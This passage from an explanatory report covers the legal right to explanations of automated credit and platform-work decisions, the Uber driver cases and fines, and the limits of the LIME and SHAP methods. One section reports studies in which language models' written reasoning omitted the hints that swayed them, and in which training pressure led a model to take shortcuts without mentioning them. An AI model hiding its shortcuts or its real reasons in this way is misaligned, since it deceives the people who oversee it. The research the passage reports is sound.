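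A published table of points lets people check the arithmetic, which is a big improvement on an expert's reconstruction or a list of vague reasons. It would help less if lenders kept using customised scores. The Wiesbaden ruling ordered the data protection authority to take action against SCHUFA, but let it choose the measures and allowed an appeal, so the woman didn't get her explanation directly from the ruling.

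### Consumer credit and the proposed changes to the GDPR

Borrowers have had a more specific right since 20 November 2026, when the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. Under Article 18(8), if a lender's assessment of a borrower involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. Borrowers can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

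The word "involves" sets a much lower bar than the GDPR's "solely", as Górski points out. This removes much of the difficulty of establishing whether a score was decisive. The duty to explain also falls on the lender, whose identity the applicant already knows, so nobody has to prove how heavily the lender relied on a credit bureau. Górski concludes that Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't apply to explanations of credit assessments because the directive covers them.

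The directive probably wouldn't have helped CK. It excludes contracts for continuing services that customers pay for in instalments as they receive them, which describes an ordinary phone contract. People in her position still depend on the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to it, which are still pending. They would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision instead.

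The proposal would also let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. At present, the motive for a request doesn't matter. According to Loschelder (2026), Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a plaintiff request his data to prepare a lawsuit to recover money. Under the new wording, a company might call a refused applicant's request abusive if they planned to sue. The applicant would have a good counterargument, since contesting an automated decision is itself a right under the GDPR, but they might have to make it in court.

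### Whether people need a justification instead

Górski thinks that even a good technical explanation doesn't give borrowers what they need. Most methods for explaining models serve developers who want to find faults. In studies that Górski took part in, lawyers struggled to understand the output of such methods, including passages of text that the software had marked as important. A model's general weights can also mislead. Income might account for half the weight across all applicants, even though credit history decided one applicant's case.

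Górski compares a lender with a judge. A judge has to set out the facts, the legal rules and an argument that connects them, but doesn't have to describe which neurons fired while reaching the verdict. A judge who relied on an expert can't just write that the expert decided, and in Górski's view a bank that relied on a credit score shouldn't be able to do so either. Górski therefore reads the right to an explanation broadly, to include a legal justification as well as a technical account.

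This argument is strongest where the law limits what a lender may consider. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a borrower's finances, and only as much as is necessary and proportionate for the loan. The lender in the example would have to explain why it counts recent credit applications, and the applicant could then argue that shopping around for credit is not relevant to a small loan.

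The best reply is that a justification can be convincing and still have nothing to do with the decision. Dun & Bradstreet could have written a sensible letter about the risks of giving contracts to people with poor credit without revealing that its own information described CK's credit as very good. She needed to know what the company had actually done, so the CJEU's words "actually applied" are important. The comparison with judges is also weaker than it looks. A higher court can examine a judge's reasons and overturn the verdict, but a lender has much more freedom to refuse a customer, and usually nobody checks its letter.

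Górski suggests that language models could eventually write justifications from the case data and the output of technical methods, with expert rules to limit false statements. This would cost lenders little, but a language model can write an equally fluent justification for a wrong score. It would be safer for the lender to first identify the factors that lowered the score and then justify only those. The loan applicant would learn that the missed payment lowered the score the most and why the lender counts missed payments, and could challenge either the record of the missed payment or the reason for counting it.

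## Uber drivers removed by software

Drivers for Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola, used the same GDPR rights as CK, years before the CJEU ruled in her case. They wanted to know why the companies had removed some of them for fraud, and how software decided which rides they got, what they earned and how they were rated. Once a company deactivates a driver's account, the driver can't get work through its app.

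### The first rulings

British drivers began the dispute in July 2020, according to *Taxi drivers want to know what Uber's algorithms know* (Meyer, 2020). They sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters, with support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data.

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court mostly sided with Uber. Uber told the court that its software only detected possible fraud, and that two employees from a specialist team had to agree before the company deactivated an account. The judges accepted this as meaningful human involvement, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making*.

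The drivers had more success against Ola, whose software deducted money from their pay when it classed a ride as invalid. The court treated these deductions as automated decisions. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the court ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and the role of each, so that drivers could check whether the deductions were correct.

Both companies also called the requests an abuse of data protection law, because the drivers planned to pool their data and use it in negotiations and lawsuits. The court disagreed because people don't normally have to say why they want their data (Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*). Pooling matters because one driver's data reveals very little about how Uber divides work among thousands of drivers. The European Commission's proposal to let companies refuse "abusive" requests could reopen this argument.

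### The appeal

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases and granted most of the drivers' requests.

| Case | What the drivers asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, deactivations | Why Uber had removed four drivers for alleged fraud | Three of the removals were automated decisions that Uber had to explain |
| Uber, other data | How software matched drivers with passengers and set fares | Uber had to explain both systems |
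| Ola | Fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, which affected work and pay | Ola had to explain how it used them |

Uber again described the work of its specialist team in Kraków, but this time the judges wanted evidence of what the team had done in these cases. They saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. They also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before a final decision. They concluded that Uber hadn't shown the checks to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*.

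The fourth driver's case was different because Uber had held an interview before the deactivation. The judges found it plausible that a person had really made that decision.

The two courts heard much the same account of the Kraków team, and the main difference was that the second court didn't take Uber's word for it. This was fairer, because only Uber had records of what its staff did. If those records had shown how often staff rejected the software's flags, and why, they would have been Uber's best defence.

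For the three automated removals, Uber had to disclose the factors it had considered and their relative weight "at an aggregate level". The information had to be complete enough for the drivers to understand why they were removed. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) interprets this as requiring Uber to explain the actual decision as well as the system in general. The CJEU took the same position in CK's case two years later.

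The judges limited this right to decisions made solely by software. Metikoš objects that the GDPR's wording allows a broader reading, and that Austria's data protection authority had adopted one in 2020. Software can largely determine a decision even when a person makes the final choice. Under the judges' limit, the driver whom Uber had interviewed didn't win a right to further information. That driver lost little, because Uber's message had described the behaviour it objected to, but another company might interview someone and still not give its reasons.

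### Fraud prevention as a reason for secrecy

Uber argued that disclosing how it detected fraud would help people evade its checks and give competitors useful information. The Court of Appeal rejected this as a reason for withholding everything. Uber had relied on an exception to the right to a copy of one's data, and the judges said this exception didn't cover information about automated decisions. They also thought Uber and Ola could give a partial explanation and still protect their secrets.

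In October 2023 the District Court considered whether Uber had complied. Two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, had still learned nothing about the automated part of their removal. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had sent them more information about the human review and again argued that the decisions weren't automated. The judge found that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties (€4,000 a day for 146 days) and refused to cap the total. She suggested that Uber might be withholding information to avoid revealing how its business worked.

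*Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023) describes the better answer Uber had given the other driver. Drivers receive a fee for some cancelled rides, and Uber suspected this driver of collecting such fees dishonestly. Its software had compared the number of rides he completed over a certain period with the number of cancelled rides that earned him a fee. He wanted to know what ratio counted as suspicious, but the judge let Uber keep that figure secret, agreeing that publishing it would make it "childishly easy" to commit fraud just below the limit.

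Suppose Uber tells a driver that he completed 20 rides in a week and collected 30 cancellation fees, a ratio of 1.5. He can check both numbers and look for evidence that he was at the pick-up point each time without knowing Uber's limit for the ratio. But if the limit is 1.4, he can't tell that he only just exceeded it, or whether Uber applied the same limit to everyone else. A court or regulator could check this in confidence, under the procedure the CJEU has since set out for trade secrets.

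This compromise seems reasonable for fraud, where the ICO also accepts the risk of gaming as a strong reason to withhold information. It would be much harder to defend for customer ratings, because a driver who learns the minimum rating has a reason to give passengers better service, which is what the rating is supposed to encourage.

### The fine

While the British drivers were in court, regulators were handling a complaint from 171 French drivers. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, submitted it in 2020 to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which passed it to its Dutch counterpart because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data outside the EU.

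On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a third fine, of €824,990,000. It concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives the two findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*:

- Uber made decisions about drivers without human involvement, which breached Article 22 of the GDPR. Its systems temporarily deactivated accounts when they detected possible fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them when ratings stayed low.
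- Uber didn't tell drivers enough about these automated decisions, which breached Article 13.

The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The regulator says Uber has since stopped the violations.

The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after one of €1.2 billion against Meta. The maximum is 4% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, gives Uber's 2025 turnover as about €44.5 billion, so the fine is a little under half the maximum of about €1.78 billion.

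Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters the suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said few drivers were affected, because it had deactivated only 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

About 120,000 people were driving for Uber in Europe around that time, according to *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, so 126 is roughly one in a thousand. But the figure of 126 covers only one of the five years and leaves out everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud. The regulator hasn't published its own count, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the fine is proportionate to the harm.

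The disagreement about permanent deactivations is factual, and Uber's records should help settle it. If staff reviewed these cases, Uber will probably have to show what they did, which it failed to do in the 2023 appeal. Uber has appealed against the fine, and the EDPB's summary of 8 October reports no final court decision.

### Finding out that software decided

Uber disclosed in its privacy notice that it used automated decisions, including to deactivate users for fraud. But its messages to the three drivers who won their appeal gave no details of what they had supposedly done. The drivers' right to an explanation depended on whether software or a person had removed them. They couldn't tell which from the general notice, so they needed more information from Uber to show they had that right. DP Tribune reports that after the 2021 rulings, a group supporting the drivers complained that workers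 had to prove a decision was automated before they could demand transparency.

The drivers also needed help to bring these cases, which someone who has just lost their income is unlikely to pursue alone. The British drivers had a union, a data rights group and a lawyer, and it still took more than three years to get the October 2023 ruling. In France, the human rights organisation submitted the complaint, and a Swiss group, PersonalData.io, helped drivers request their data.

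Data that drivers obtain for one case can also support another. WIE International, a Dutch foundation, is suing Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries over automated pay and ride allocation. It obtained data on completed rides through access requests and had consultants at Oxera analyse it. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, reports that hourly earnings fell for 48% of drivers in the Dutch data and 66.7% in the British data. The average losses were €7,508 and £5,337 a year.

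These are preliminary estimates that one side paid for, and drivers who request their data may not be typical. About half of the Dutch drivers didn't lose money. Still, no single driver could have produced such figures from their own account, which shows why the drivers wanted to pool their data.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024 for people who find work through apps, of whom there are about 43 million in the EU. It makes it easier for them to claim the status of employees, but its rules on automated decisions also protect the self-employed. The main ones are:

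- Platforms must tell workers in writing which automated systems they use, what kinds of decisions these make or support, and which factors matter most.
- Workers' representatives must receive more detailed information about the systems.
- A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.
- The platform must give written reasons for such a decision by the day it takes effect.
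- The worker can ask for a human review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

These rules would have removed several of the obstacles in the Uber cases. The drivers would have received reasons without having to ask. They wouldn't have had to prove that software alone made the decision, because the duty also covers decisions that software only supports. Their union could have learned how the system worked without first collecting data from individual drivers.

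The rule that a person must decide is easier to evade, because an employee could approve every suspension the software suggests. Written reasons should help expose this, particularly if many drivers receive the same wording.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, but only four of the 27 met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by the day before (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The fourth was apparently Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). No government had voted against the directive, and only Germany had abstained (Thoughts of European, 2026, *Zero for 27*).

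Drivers in the other countries generally can't rely on the directive against a private company such as Uber until those countries pass their laws. France, where the complaint that led to the fine began, was still drafting its law in December. The directive doesn't cover work in the UK, so it wouldn't help the British drivers who started the Amsterdam cases.

### Recruitment in 2027

European regulators plan to examine hiring next. In November 2026 the EDPB chose the topic for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, in which national authorities examine the same issue in their own countries. They will look at automated recruitment decisions, including those made with AI tools, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. The timing is good because the AI Act's duties for recruitment tools don't start until December 2027, while the GDPR already applies.

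The question that decided the Uber appeal, whether a person or the software made the decision, will come up again. The supermarket chain in the earlier example could say that its recruiters choose whom to interview, although they read only the top 20 applications. A regulator could ask how often they look further down the list or reject the software's ranking. Without records of this, the chain may struggle as much as Uber did to show that a person made the decision.

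## Tests of what computed explanations can show

A lender can work out its reasons by hand if it uses the loan formula, but it needs software to compute them if it uses an opaque model. Its refusal letter is then only as good as the method the software uses. Researchers have tested what these methods reveal, mostly on data about loans and criminal risk.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple formula to a model's results for slightly altered copies of the applicant's data. In the version that Freiesleben and colleagues define, the formula is a weighted sum, and its weights are the explanation.

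On the loan formula, LIME would return the formula's weights (2, −40, −15 and 5), because the model is already a weighted sum. Most opaque models aren't weighted sums, so the weights LIME fits to them depend on how widely it spreads its copies. Those weights also change a little from run to run, because LIME generates the copies randomly.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) shows that this randomness can make real changes in explanations hard to detect. It compares explanations for 120 cases after grouping numerical inputs into bands, as a lender might replace exact incomes with "20 to 40 thousand". With five or more bands, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on the same data, so comparing two single runs couldn't distinguish a real change from noise. With three bands, SHAP's explanations shifted by about 5% of the total, enough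 to reorder the middle-ranked inputs, even where the prediction hardly changed. The top three inputs kept their places, which is reassuring for letters that name only a few reasons.

### SHAP and Shapley values

SHAP uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. In SHAP, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the model's output. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the value of input j as:

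φ(j) = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that doesn't include j, and |S| is the number of inputs in that group. The term v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is what j adds to the group. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the inputs in which the members of S come first and j comes next. So φ(j) is what j adds on average, over every order in which the software could reveal the inputs.

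Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a rule that refuses an applicant only if their income is below 35,000 and they have missed a payment. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. The software compares the refused applicant, who meets both conditions, with someone who meets neither.

| Facts about the applicant that the software has revealed | Output |
|---|---:|
| None | 0 |
| Income | 0 |
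| Missed payment | 0 |
| Both | 1 |

If the software reveals income first, income adds 0 and the missed payment then adds 1. In the opposite order, the missed payment adds 0 and income adds 1. Each order has a weight of ½:

φ(income) = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½

The missed payment also gets ½, so the two values add up to 1, the difference between the two people's results. Shapley values always add up in this way. Inputs that play equal roles also get equal values, and an input that never changes the output gets zero.

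These properties make the division fair in a mathematical sense, but the applicant can't tell from it what to change. Under this rule, either a higher income or a clean payment record would have been enough for approval. If the rule instead refused anyone who met either condition, whichever fact the software revealed first would add 1 and the other would add 0. Each would still get a SHAP value of ½, but the applicant would have to change both to be approved.

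The values also depend on the comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) includes "Compared to what?" among the questions to settle for every such method. Suppose the comparison person has also missed a payment but earns more. Under the first rule, which requires both conditions for a refusal, income now gets the full 1 and the missed payment gets 0.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) explains that for a weighted sum, each SHAP value is the input's weight multiplied by the input's difference from its average. For income in the loan formula, this is 2 × (30 − 50) = −40. When the comparison group is all applicants, SHAP therefore gives the same shortfalls as one of the two official American methods for choosing credit reasons.

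The software also needs a way to leave an input out. It can fill the gap with other applicants' values, or estimate the missing fact from the known ones, for example by assuming a higher income for someone who has lived at one address for 20 years. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two methods give the same result only when the inputs are independent, and facts about people rarely are.

### How often the methods disagree

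For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 said they had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They counted explanations as conflicting if they gave different top factors, ranked the factors differently, or differed on whether a factor helped or hurt. One data scientist had seen one method show a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse a loan while another showed it as a reason not to refuse.

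The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs than on the criminal data with seven, which is a bad sign for lenders whose models use hundreds. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which parts of a photograph mattered, and some pairs agreed consistently.

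Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction to find out how people choose between conflicting explanations. When SHAP was one of the conflicting methods, participants chose it about two-thirds of the time. Some preferred a method because of its theory or because it was newer, and others picked the explanation that matched their intuition. Fourteen participants, a small sample, had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Twelve of them used a personal rule of thumb or didn't know what to do, and two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model.

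Choosing explanations by intuition is particularly risky in lending. If a model does something strange, an accurate explanation will look strange too, so a lender that keeps only the explanations that look sensible will discard its best evidence of a fault.

Sarpong and Commey argue that two methods often calculate different things, so asking which is correct is usually the wrong question. For the loan formula, if the software doesn't rescale the inputs, LIME gives missed payments the largest weight (−40) and income the smallest (2). When SHAP compares the applicant with all applicants, it gives income the largest value (−40) and missed payments only −20. Both are right, because LIME describes the effect of one more missed payment or one more thousand in income, while SHAP describes how each fact contributes to the gap between this applicant and the average.

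This explains much of the disagreement but doesn't help an applicant whose letter lists only "the main factors". Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish such results. A lender could adopt the most important part by stating the method and the comparison group in its letter.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. This would make letters more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

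### Different models, different reasons

Thackshanaramana used one method, SHAP, and varied the model instead, making 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models across 24 datasets. Among pairs that made the same predictions, 35.4% had substantially different explanations, defined as a correlation below 0.5 between their rankings of the inputs. Explanations were mostly similar for models of the same type and differed most between types, for example between a linear formula and a model built from decision trees.

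More data won't necessarily make a tree-based model and a model that simply adds up the effects of its inputs divide credit among those inputs in the same way. When the effect of one input depends on another, only the tree-based model can represent this, so the difference will remain. Thackshanaramana proves a version of this result under certain assumptions.

This finding is only limited evidence against SHAP, because two models can reach the same result in different ways, and an explanation should describe the one the lender actually used. But it does mean that a lender choosing between two equally accurate models is also choosing which reasons its applicants will receive.

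Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found a related problem in a model trained on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs overall, but SHAP ranked LIME's top input eleventh. SHAP also ranked a previous default sixteenth of the 17 inputs, because defaults had already lowered the applicant's loan grade, a separate input that it ranked second. A letter that named the loan grade would be accurate about the model, but an applicant whose file wrongly recorded a default would probably not learn of the error from it.

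### The argument from opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this ambiguity defeats the purpose of explanations when the two sides want different things. A developer looking for faults in its own model wants the most revealing explanation. A lender that has just refused someone knows that the person may use the explanation against it. The argument runs as follows:

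1. The lender has an interest in giving an explanation that the applicant can't use to contest the decision.
2. A complicated model has no single true reason for a result, so many different explanations are defensible.
3. The lender chooses the method, its settings, the comparison data and the model itself, and can therefore influence which explanation comes out.
4. Nobody outside can prove that the choice was wrong, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with.

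Bordt and colleagues support the second and third steps with experiments. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Fewer than half of those that worked for a tree-based model also worked for a simpler model that made the same decision. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the comparison data from one group to everyone shifted almost all the importance from one input to another. These differences arose without deliberate manipulation, but Popoola and Sheppard note that developers can also design explanations to hide what a model uses.

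They add that an examiner can check an explanation only by running test cases through the model. An examiner who can do that may as well test the model for discrimination directly and ignore the explanation. Where society isn't willing to leave this discretion to the lender, they recommend models that people can read.

The first premise is only partly true. A lender loses money when it refuses someone who would have repaid, so it has some interest in finding its mistakes. But correcting one mistake earns it little, and admitting a systematic fault could bring lawsuits, so the premise probably holds where it matters most.

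A regulator could weaken the third premise by prescribing the method and the comparison group. A rule can remove discretion even if, as Bordt and colleagues would object, no choice is uniquely right. Accounting standards also settle questions that have several reasonable answers, which makes it harder for a company to pick whichever answer suits it. The lender could still choose its model, but only before knowing who would complain.

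The point about examiners is convincing for discrimination across thousands of applicants, but much less so for one person. Most refused applicants have no examiner and get only the letter. If it mentions missed payments and they have never missed one, they have learned something they can use in a dispute, whatever the lender intended. But applicants can't rely on the lender to choose the explanation they need.

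### What would show that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues set out formally what an applicant would have to show. They distinguish three decisions:

| Decision | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Whether the applicant would in fact repay |
| Epistemically correct | The true probability of repayment, given the true facts about the applicant, and the lender's threshold |
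| Actual | The model's estimate of that probability, given the facts in the lender's file, and the same threshold |

Suppose the lender approves anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. An applicant whose true chance is 90%, but whose chance the model estimates at 70%, can contest the refusal on epistemic grounds. An applicant whose true chance is 70%, and who would have repaid, can contest it only on normative grounds. Both applicants are holding the lender to its own standards, so neither has to argue that the threshold is unfair.

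They then prove that common explanation methods fail to show either kind of error. If two almost identical applicants fall on either side of the pass mark but deserve the same decision, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, and that mistake could be the approval. A counterfactual explanation showing how small a change would have led to approval therefore reveals an error in one of the two decisions, but not necessarily in the refusal.

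LIME has a similar limit. Suppose it shows that a higher income would lower an applicant's estimated chance of repaying, when a higher income should raise it. If LIME's sum fits the model closely enough, the model's estimates must be inaccurate for some similar applicants, but the refusal could still be right. These results also assume that the applicant's intuition is correct. It may not be, since very high incomes sometimes come from unstable self-employment.

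Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence should overturn a decision, and some are much easier to use than others. The easiest is evidence that the data was wrong. If the correct facts would have led the same model to approve the loan, the lender can reject the challenge only by doubting its own model.

Disagreement between equally good models is harder to interpret. Suppose a lender could have trained 100 such models, of which 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about the applicant. This doesn't mean that a refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because the 30 models that would approve may be the mistaken ones. The disagreement does show that the result depended partly on arbitrary choices during training, which is a good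 reason for a person to look at the case.

The third kind is a relevant fact that the model left out. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with more information makes no more mistakes on average than one with less. But lenders seldom have a second model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade a person that the fact matters.

### The namesake

Credit files sometimes mix up people with the same name. Suppose the missed payment and both recent credit applications in the loan example belong to the applicant's namesake. The true score is:

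300 + (2 × 30) − (40 × 0) − (15 × 0) + (5 × 2) = 370

The pass mark is 350, so the refusal is wrong by the lender's own rule. Yet the statement "with an income of 55 thousand, you would have passed" is still true, because the model would have approved that income even with the namesake's debts in the file. The applicant learns nothing about the error and may spend years trying to earn more. Other answers would have been more or less useful:

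| What the lender provides | What the applicant can discover |
|---|---|
| "With an income of 55 thousand, you would have passed" | Neither error |
| "Income and length of residence lowered your score the most" | Neither error |
| "Missed payments lowered your score" | The missed payment |
| The four facts in the file | Both errors |
| The four facts, and the result with corrected facts | Both errors, and that the refusal was wrong |

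Discovering only the missed payment wouldn't be enough, because correcting it would still leave the score below 350.

Huang and Grote reach the same conclusion with a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. If the bank happened to tell her the lower ratio that would have been enough for approval, and her true ratio was already below it, she would spot the mistake. But errors can occur in any input, so nobody can design an explanation that always points to the wrong one. The bank could more easily show her its record and ask whether it is correct.

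### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote require less evidence than Freiesleben and colleagues. They call a decision contestable if the person has enough information to demand a review, even if that information wouldn't be enough to overturn the decision. Counterfactuals are more useful by this standard. "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" is a strong reason to reopen a decision, even if one more year of experience would also have led to an interview.

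An employer is unlikely to volunteer a counterfactual showing that an applicant's race or sex changed the decision. Such a counterfactual also gives the applicant no advice for next time, so one counterfactual rarely both reveals discrimination and helps the applicant improve. There may also be many counterfactuals to check. A tool that rejected a Black woman might also have rejected her as a white woman or as a Black man, but accepted her as a white man. With five such characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to test. Many tools don't take race as an input, so testing them would mean changing inputs linked to race, such as neighbourhood.

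Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put their own questions to the model, up to a limit, and Freiesleben and colleagues propose something similar. This addresses Bordt and colleagues' worry about the lender choosing the explanation, and it lets people use what they know about their own lives. The applicant with the namesake would only need to ask what the result would have been with no missed payments and no recent applications.

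The limit on the number of questions is necessary because enough answers would let a competitor copy the model and could reveal other people's data. It would matter little to someone correcting a file, but much more to someone looking for discrimination. Huang and Grote suggest having case workers who know the law and the model help people choose their questions. They admit that this costs money, and that well-off applicants may be better at using what they learn to game the system. A case worker or regulator could also put more questions to the model in confidence.

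The answers would have to come from the model that made the decision. If the lender has since updated that model, or kept no record of which version it used, the applicant could get answers that don't apply to the decision.

### Language models that state their own reasons

A language model can read an application, recommend a decision and write the letter. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may not describe what influenced the result, so it may not remove the need for LIME or SHAP.

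In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space didn't cause the omissions.

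Both models are now old, and the tests used exam questions rather than loan applications, but the design would work well for lending. A researcher could add an irrelevant detail to an application, such as a remark by a branch manager, and see whether the decision changes and whether the remark appears in the stated reasons. A mention would be useful evidence, but its absence would mean very little if models leave out most of the hints they use.

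Training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

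Suppose a lender notices that its model's draft letters sometimes mention an applicant's age or neighbourhood, and trains the model to stop mentioning them. The letters would then look lawful, but the model might still use age and neighbourhood in its decisions, and the lender would have lost the clearest sign of it.

Another arrangement separates the decision from the writing. Pratama and Tseng used one model to score loan applications, calculated the main factors with SHAP and LIME, and had a small language model explain those factors in words, with instructions not to add reasons of its own. In the case they examined, an applicant with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000 to start a business, and the scoring model estimated a 94% risk of default. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor, but the explanation omitted it and attributed the risk to the applicant's age,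 income and business plans, all of which had lowered the estimate.

This is one case with a small, old language model, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur, and current models would probably make fewer. Checking for them takes little effort, however common they are. Pratama and Tseng recommend that before a letter goes out, software check that every factor in the text was on the list, that each has the right direction, and that the largest is included. If a letter fails, the lender can send a standard template. These checks would have caught the error in this letter, but they can't catch mistakes in the SHAP or LIME values.

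### A letter from the model that decided

When the same language model makes the decision and writes the letter, there is no separate list of factors to check the letter against. A letter written afterwards may reflect the decision even less accurately than the reasoning that preceded the decision. American lenders must give the reasons they actually considered, and the CJEU requires an account of the procedure a company "actually applied". The model's own statement is weak evidence of either, even if it would justify a refusal well.

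The lender can test the letter by changing facts in the application and running it again. If the letter cites a missed payment, the lender can remove the missed payment and see whether the decision changes. It should run each version several times, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. It should also change facts that the letter doesn't mention, such as the applicant's name or neighbourhood. If changing the name reverses the decision, the letter omits a reason.

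A missed payment may have mattered even if removing it doesn't change the decision, since a low income might have been enough for a refusal by itself. To find out, the lender would have to change several facts together, and with a long application it can't try every combination. For an ordinary loan, it would be simpler to make the decision with a readable formula and use the language model only to put the result into plain words.

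## What people understand from an explanation

People may misunderstand an accurate, clearly written explanation, or not know what to do after reading it. At least 107 experiments published between 2001 and 2025 tested how people respond to explanations of AI systems. Most took place online, and many used mock-ups instead of working systems. Many found that explanations increased trust in the system, others found no effect, and a few found that trust fell.

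More trust is an improvement only if the system is right. An applicant wrongly refused a loan is better off distrusting the decision, but few of these experiments tested whether people noticed wrong results. People can also be satisfied with an explanation without being able to predict what the system would do or get a better result next time.

### Confidence and wrong refusals

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested explanations of credit decisions on 8,860 UK adults for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders. Participants imagined being the applicant in five cases. An algorithm had approved one application and refused four, three of them wrongly. The researchers warned participants that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for correct answers.

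Each participant received one of four kinds of explanation at random:

- all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the average for past applicants
- only the factors that the algorithm used, with the importance and direction of each
- the factors used, with their importance, sources and averages
- the same as the third, plus the exact decision rule

In the first wrong refusal, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In the second, the algorithm refused someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of a debt collection account. In the third, it ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

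| Share of participants who | All data | Factors used | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |
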